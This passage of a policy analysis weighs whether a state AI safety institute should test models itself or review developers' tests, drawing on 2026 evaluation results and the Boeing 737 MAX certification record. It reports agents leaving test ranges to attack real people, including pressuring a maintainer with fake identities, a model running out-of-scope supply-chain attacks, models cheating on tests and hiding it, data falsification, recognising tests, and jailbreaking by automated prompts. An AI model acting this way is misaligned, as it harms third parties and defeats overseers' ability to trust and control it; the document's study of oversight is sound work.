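In the example above, one release requires 400 person-days of testing. An institute with 22 testers would finish in about 18 working days, within the 30 days that the American voluntary framework allows. With three-day reviews, the institute's work falls to 200 person-days per release, but if it has cut its staff to 11 testers, it still needs about 18 working days. If the outside testers also need 18 working days, the whole process takes more than seven weeks. An institute that cuts its staff in proportion to its workload therefore finishes its own work no faster, and it starts later because it has to wait for the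 outside tests.

Releases that come close together make this worse. If two developers submit models in the same week, the institute has to make one wait or review both less carefully. To avoid this, it would have to keep spare staff, which would use up some of the saving, or call on outside experts it has approved in advance, as Stein and colleagues suggest.

A better way to save time is to audit the test methods before the model arrives. If the institute spent three person-days a year reviewing the method of each of the 40 tests, and one person-day per release checking each test's logs, its yearly review work would fall from 1,440 person-days to 600. Eleven people could do the log checks and replications for one release in 11 working days. They could start earlier if testers handed over each test's logs as soon as that test finished. Auditing methods in advance works only while the tests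 stay the same, and a new kind of model may need new ones.

The institute could also postpone replication until after release, when there is less time pressure. That is reasonable if the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, but it is a poor choice if anyone can download the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

Primary testing can produce public findings quickly. AISI released its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, while METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report took about ten weeks. The comparison is loose because METR was judging a broad argument about risk, but reviewers often have to wait for answers that a tester could find in its own logs.

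### If AI agents run the tests

AISI already automates part of its testing. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. Primary testing would need far fewer staff if agents could also set up test environments, run the model and sort the transcripts.

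Automation could considerably weaken the case for review. If it cuts the time needed to run a test from ten person-days to two, while a review still takes one, primary testing takes 960 person-days a year and review with replication takes 672. The institute then saves little more than one full-time job. If a review takes three days, it requires more staff time than running the test. Review keeps its advantage only if automation speeds up reviewing about as much as testing.

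AI tools may help auditors less than they help testers. An automated tester succeeds if it finds one way to make a model do something dangerous, and a person can check that result. An automated auditor has to notice what is missing or false in a large record, and a person can't easily check that it noticed everything. METR's AI agents overlooked a large amount of data in the Hugging Face transcripts, which suggests that auditors will need to supervise such tools closely for now.

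Automated testing needs supervision too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early work on whether models can tamper with their own evaluations. Some tests, such as biology uplift trials, will stay slow no matter how capable the software is.

Automation also moves costs from staff to computing, and review saves more on computing than on staff. Reading a transcript takes little computing power, so an institute that replicates a fifth of the tests pays roughly a fifth of what it would cost to run them all. In the Zero Energy test, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If all 480 tests in the example needed 100 runs at that price, the institute would spend about $8.1 million a year on primary testing or $1.6 million on replication. Most tests are shorter than Zero Energy, so the real bill would probably be lower, at least until longer tests become normal. But $8.1 million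 is about a tenth of AISI's yearly budget and most of what Congress gives the US center, so the center might have to leave expensive tests to others even if it needed no extra staff to run them.

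## What is lost when the institute stops testing first-hand

An institute that moves from testing to review loses independent evidence about particular models, and its staff stop gaining the expertise that comes from running tests. It can lose one without the other. If its staff practice on models that anyone can download, they keep some of their skill, but the institute gets no evidence of its own about unreleased models. If it pays a contractor to run its tests, it still gets that evidence, but the experience goes to the contractor's staff.

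Three findings that AISI published in 2026 give a rough idea of how much evidence could be lost without first-hand testing. For each, we can ask what the developer had already reported and whether a reviewer would have found the same thing.

### A hardened network

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed its 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Another range, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no planted route to the goal. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra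 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

OpenAI had reached a similar general conclusion three months earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a private evaluator, had also measured a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra did not solve most of the firm's medium and hard challenges (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

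A reviewer who read both reports would therefore have known that the model was dangerous. AISI added a demonstration on a whole defended network, which the NCSC could use to warn British organizations. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A reviewing institute could have required someone else to run such a test, if it had thought to.

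If AISI had only reviewed the tests, it might have missed a less obvious finding. Help Net Security reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen on any earlier cyber range. An auditor could find this behavior in the transcripts, but would recognize it as new only after reading many transcripts from earlier models.

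### Attacks on real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the ranges and acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

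In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it in several cases.

OpenAI learned from AISI on 3 August what its model had done (OpenAI, 2026). After other incidents involving its models, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. But it did not cover the AISI runs, so it could not have found these attacks.

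A method audit could in principle have established the same facts, since AISI itself did so by reading transcripts, partly with automated scanning. But AISI held all the records, and a network alarm had told it where to look. If a private firm had run the test, the institute would have depended on that firm's alarms and honesty. That might still have worked, since one day after AISI's discovery, the evaluation firm Irregular told OpenAI that models in Irregular's own tests had reached the internet through a misconfiguration. One model had broken into a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

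Replication would have been less reliable. If about one run in 12 goes wrong, as in AISI's test, 20 repeat runs have an 82 percent chance of showing at least one such case. But the most serious behavior came mainly from a single agent. If it occurs once in 122 runs, 20 repeats have only a 15 percent chance of showing it. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which is only roughly true here because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A careful institute would also have restricted internet access for the repeats, so the agents could not have attacked anyone outside.

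Although AISI discovered the behavior by testing, its own choices helped cause it. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds. An institute that only reviewed tests would not itself expose the public to such mistakes, but the firms that took over its testing could, as Irregular did.

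### When the developer's test gave the opposite answer

The third finding is the strongest argument for first-hand testing, because OpenAI's own evidence suggested the opposite. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the secret flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In its summary of the system card, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope.

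AISI based a different test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, presumably including the July incident. It put each model in a simulated cyber exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools and websites, so nothing could reach a real system. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which targets a system through software it relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

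OpenAI had included earlier AISI results in its system card, in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The rate depends on the setup, so neither 12 nor 29 percent is a fixed property of the model. The comparison with Sol is more informative. Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's.

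A method audit or an exact replication of OpenAI's test would probably have confirmed the score of zero. Even a second independent tester might have agreed with OpenAI. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 percent for Sol. A new test revealed the problem, and the people who designed it had recently watched a model do something similar.

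One weakness in AISI's evidence is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes noticed errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test. It also often requested permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. The favorable results have a similar problem, since Apollo found that at maximum effort Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of its samples.

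Independent findings also help the public only if someone publishes them. OpenAI published AISI's results on the day it released the model, but the security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings of this kind. AISI then published its own account. If the US center had made the same discovery while the White House barred it from publishing, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to disclose it.

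### What testers learn by testing

People who run tests learn how they can go wrong. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began with public hacking challenges but moved to building its own networks because the challenges were too simple, lacked realism and rarely included a defender watching for intruders. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area offers little reassurance about the others. Someone who saw only a table of scores would have little reason to suspect either problem.

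Elicitation depends especially on this kind of experience. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A tester who has seen this will ask whether a low score reflects the model's ability or too small a budget. A reviewer without that experience can ask the same question but is less able to judge whether the answer is plausible. If a firm claims that more computing power would have made no difference, experienced testers can compare the claim with their own runs.

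Testing can also show that an audit method is unreliable. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. An auditor who checked for cheating only by reading the model's reasoning would miss some of it. In another exercise, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have given it little information about its surroundings. The agent identified both AISI, by name, and one of the agent's human operators (AISI). An institute that knew this would ask for more than a firm's assurance that its models couldn't recognize a test.

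AISI has published these lessons, so a reviewer can read them. In summer 2026, an institute that had never run a test could have learned about the danger of internet access from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular. An institute that stopped testing today would probably remain a competent reviewer for a while.

Published lessons from testing go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. If people who test models every week can fall behind, people who only read about tests will probably fall further behind. Some knowledge is also hard to write down, such as when an odd line in a transcript deserves a second look. If every public body became a reviewer, the published lessons would come only from developers and private firms, which might not want to disclose their mistakes.

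The effect on recruitment is less certain. Many AISI staff turned down much higher pay at AI companies, perhaps partly for the chance to test unreleased models. Reviewing other people's reports would probably appeal to fewer of them. A reviewing institute might instead attract people who like auditing, but it would also need some who could replicate tests.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' staff. Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer proposes how to show this through tests, analysis and inspections. The FAA then decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.

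Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of its employees make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and, when it developed the 737 MAX, also selected them. Under the older system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could activate it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

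Boeing's first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees each time. During development in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

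The FAA kept the authority to examine MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, but gave it little attention because Boeing had described it as a modification of an existing system with a limited role. An AI institute could make the same mistake if a developer described a new ability as a minor update and nobody at the institute knew enough to question the description.

But the crashes do not clearly show that the FAA failed for lack of skill. In its 2020 report, the House Transportation Committee also blamed Boeing for withholding information and for putting cost and schedule ahead of safety. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the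 FAA group that set training requirements. More knowledgeable officials might have asked better questions, but Boeing might still have given them false answers.

Expertise also helps little if managers ignore it. The committee described cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists, including a dispute about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables. The international panel thought that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently engaged. The record therefore supports the narrow conclusion that a reviewer who does not understand a system may not know which parts of it to examine.

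Stein and colleagues nevertheless rank aviation second among their nine industries for public involvement. The ranking reflects which stages of auditing public bodies take part in, and the FAA takes part in all of them. It writes the rules, makes some of the findings itself, takes part in flight tests and issues the certificate. But private individuals do most of the individual tasks. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2004 that they performed more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities, a category that includes examining pilots as well as aircraft. A safety institute could likewise take part in every stage of AI testing and still see very little of it first-hand.

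Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA approves the individual members of a company's certification unit, and the company may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. The law authorized money to hire more engineers and specialists in software and human factors, which suggests Congress thought better disclosure would not be enough without people who could understand it.

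The reform left open how much a regulator needs to see for itself. In January 2024 a manufacturing fault caused a panel to blow off a 737 MAX in flight. Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off, with too much focus on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA responded by putting more inspectors in the factories.

### The case for keeping state capacity

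The policy writer Dean Ball made a similar argument for AI in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in early 2025. Ball opposed much of the Biden administration's AI policy, but he thought assessing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe was plainly a job for government. The US institute already had skilled staff and testing agreements with the leading developers. If the Trump administration closed it, the government would have to rebuild that capacity elsewhere with almost no interruption, and he doubted this was worth the effort. He wanted the institute's funding increased.

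Ball wrote after the administration had suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who made up virtually all of the institute's staff. The firings did not happen at the institute, but they could have removed most of the government's experience in testing frontier models within weeks.

Ball makes a stronger case for why the state needs this capacity than for how many tests it must run to keep it. He accepts that one institute could never write tests for every use of AI, and suggests that it help private evaluators by publishing tools and guidelines and perhaps funding new tests. An institute could do all this and still leave much of the testing to others. But Ball was reassured partly because the institute had no regulatory powers. A reviewing institute that could take away a firm's license would have such powers, so his essay doesn't straightforwardly support the reviewer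 model.

### How a reviewing institute can stay in practice

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest way for staff to practice testing without a developer's permission. Staff can fine-tune them, remove their safeguards and examine their internals. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also tested another open model, Kimi K3, jointly with the US center.

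The drawback of practicing on open models is that staff would work with older capabilities. UK AISI warned that its comparison did not predict whether later open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An institute that used only open models might not have been able to see behavior like that of Mythos 5 until months after AISI did.

Staff exchanges would help with newer models. An official who spends six months on a developer's testing team could learn which tools and shortcuts its staff use. The institute would need the developer's consent, along with rules about confidential information and about which companies a returning official may review.

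Replication keeps staff in practice on the newest models, but they learn little about elicitation if they only run a finished harness from the developer. They use most of the skills that primary testing requires when they have to build some of the tasks and try to beat the reported score.

The last option is to reserve some tests for the institute. In the earlier example of 40 test runs for each release, the institute could keep five, one for each area of risk, and spend about an eighth of the testing days needed for all 40. Spreading the reserved tests across areas matters because people who are good at cyber ranges cannot necessarily judge a biology trial.

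The evidence from 2026 suggests that this mixed design is better than pure review, since AISI's test of Astra found something that checking OpenAI's results would probably have missed. But the FAA also had a mixed design, and it did not examine MCAS closely. An institute that chose its reserved tests from developers' summaries could make the same mistake. It might have concluded from OpenAI's summary of Astra's alignment that attacks outside the permitted scope were a shrinking problem, and left testing for them to others.

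The institute should therefore keep part of its testing time free for questions its own staff raise, including new tests based on recent incidents. Whenever a model changes substantially, the institute should reconsider which tests it reserves for itself. It should keep some tasks secret, because a developer that knows exactly what the state will test can prepare for it.

A mixed design still depends on developers granting access. AISI could switch off the cyber classifiers only because developers trusted it to. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Stricter conditions may be reasonable, since such tests can harm third parties, but they could also prevent an institute from measuring what a model can do. Without a legal right to the model, the institute could lose its first-hand evidence and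 its practice at testing.

### Signs that skill is eroding

An institute may not notice that it is losing skill, because a reviewer who misses errors sees only reports that look sound. To detect this, it could track several measures from the day it starts handing tests over.

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The institute's best score on an open-weight model, compared with outside teams' best scores | The gap widens from year to year |
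| Errors that audits catch, as a share of all those that replication later exposes | The share falls |
| Exercises in which staff examine models with planted hidden properties | Staff miss properties that outside teams find |
| Staff who have run a full test on a new frontier model in the past year | The number falls, or one area of risk has nobody left |
| Technical questions that the institute can settle only by asking the developer | The share rises |

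The first comparison uses open-weight models because everyone has the same access to them. On a closed model, the institute might score lower only because the developer had withheld a tool.

For the second measure, the institute should audit each report before it replicates the result, and it must choose some of the replications at random. Suppose replication exposes ten errors in each of two years, and the audits had caught six of them in the first year and two in the second. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 17 percent of the time even if the auditors were as good as before. A small institute should therefore look for several measures worsening together. It should also ask an outside body to run the exercises with planted properties, so that its own staff don't design and score the tests of their own work.
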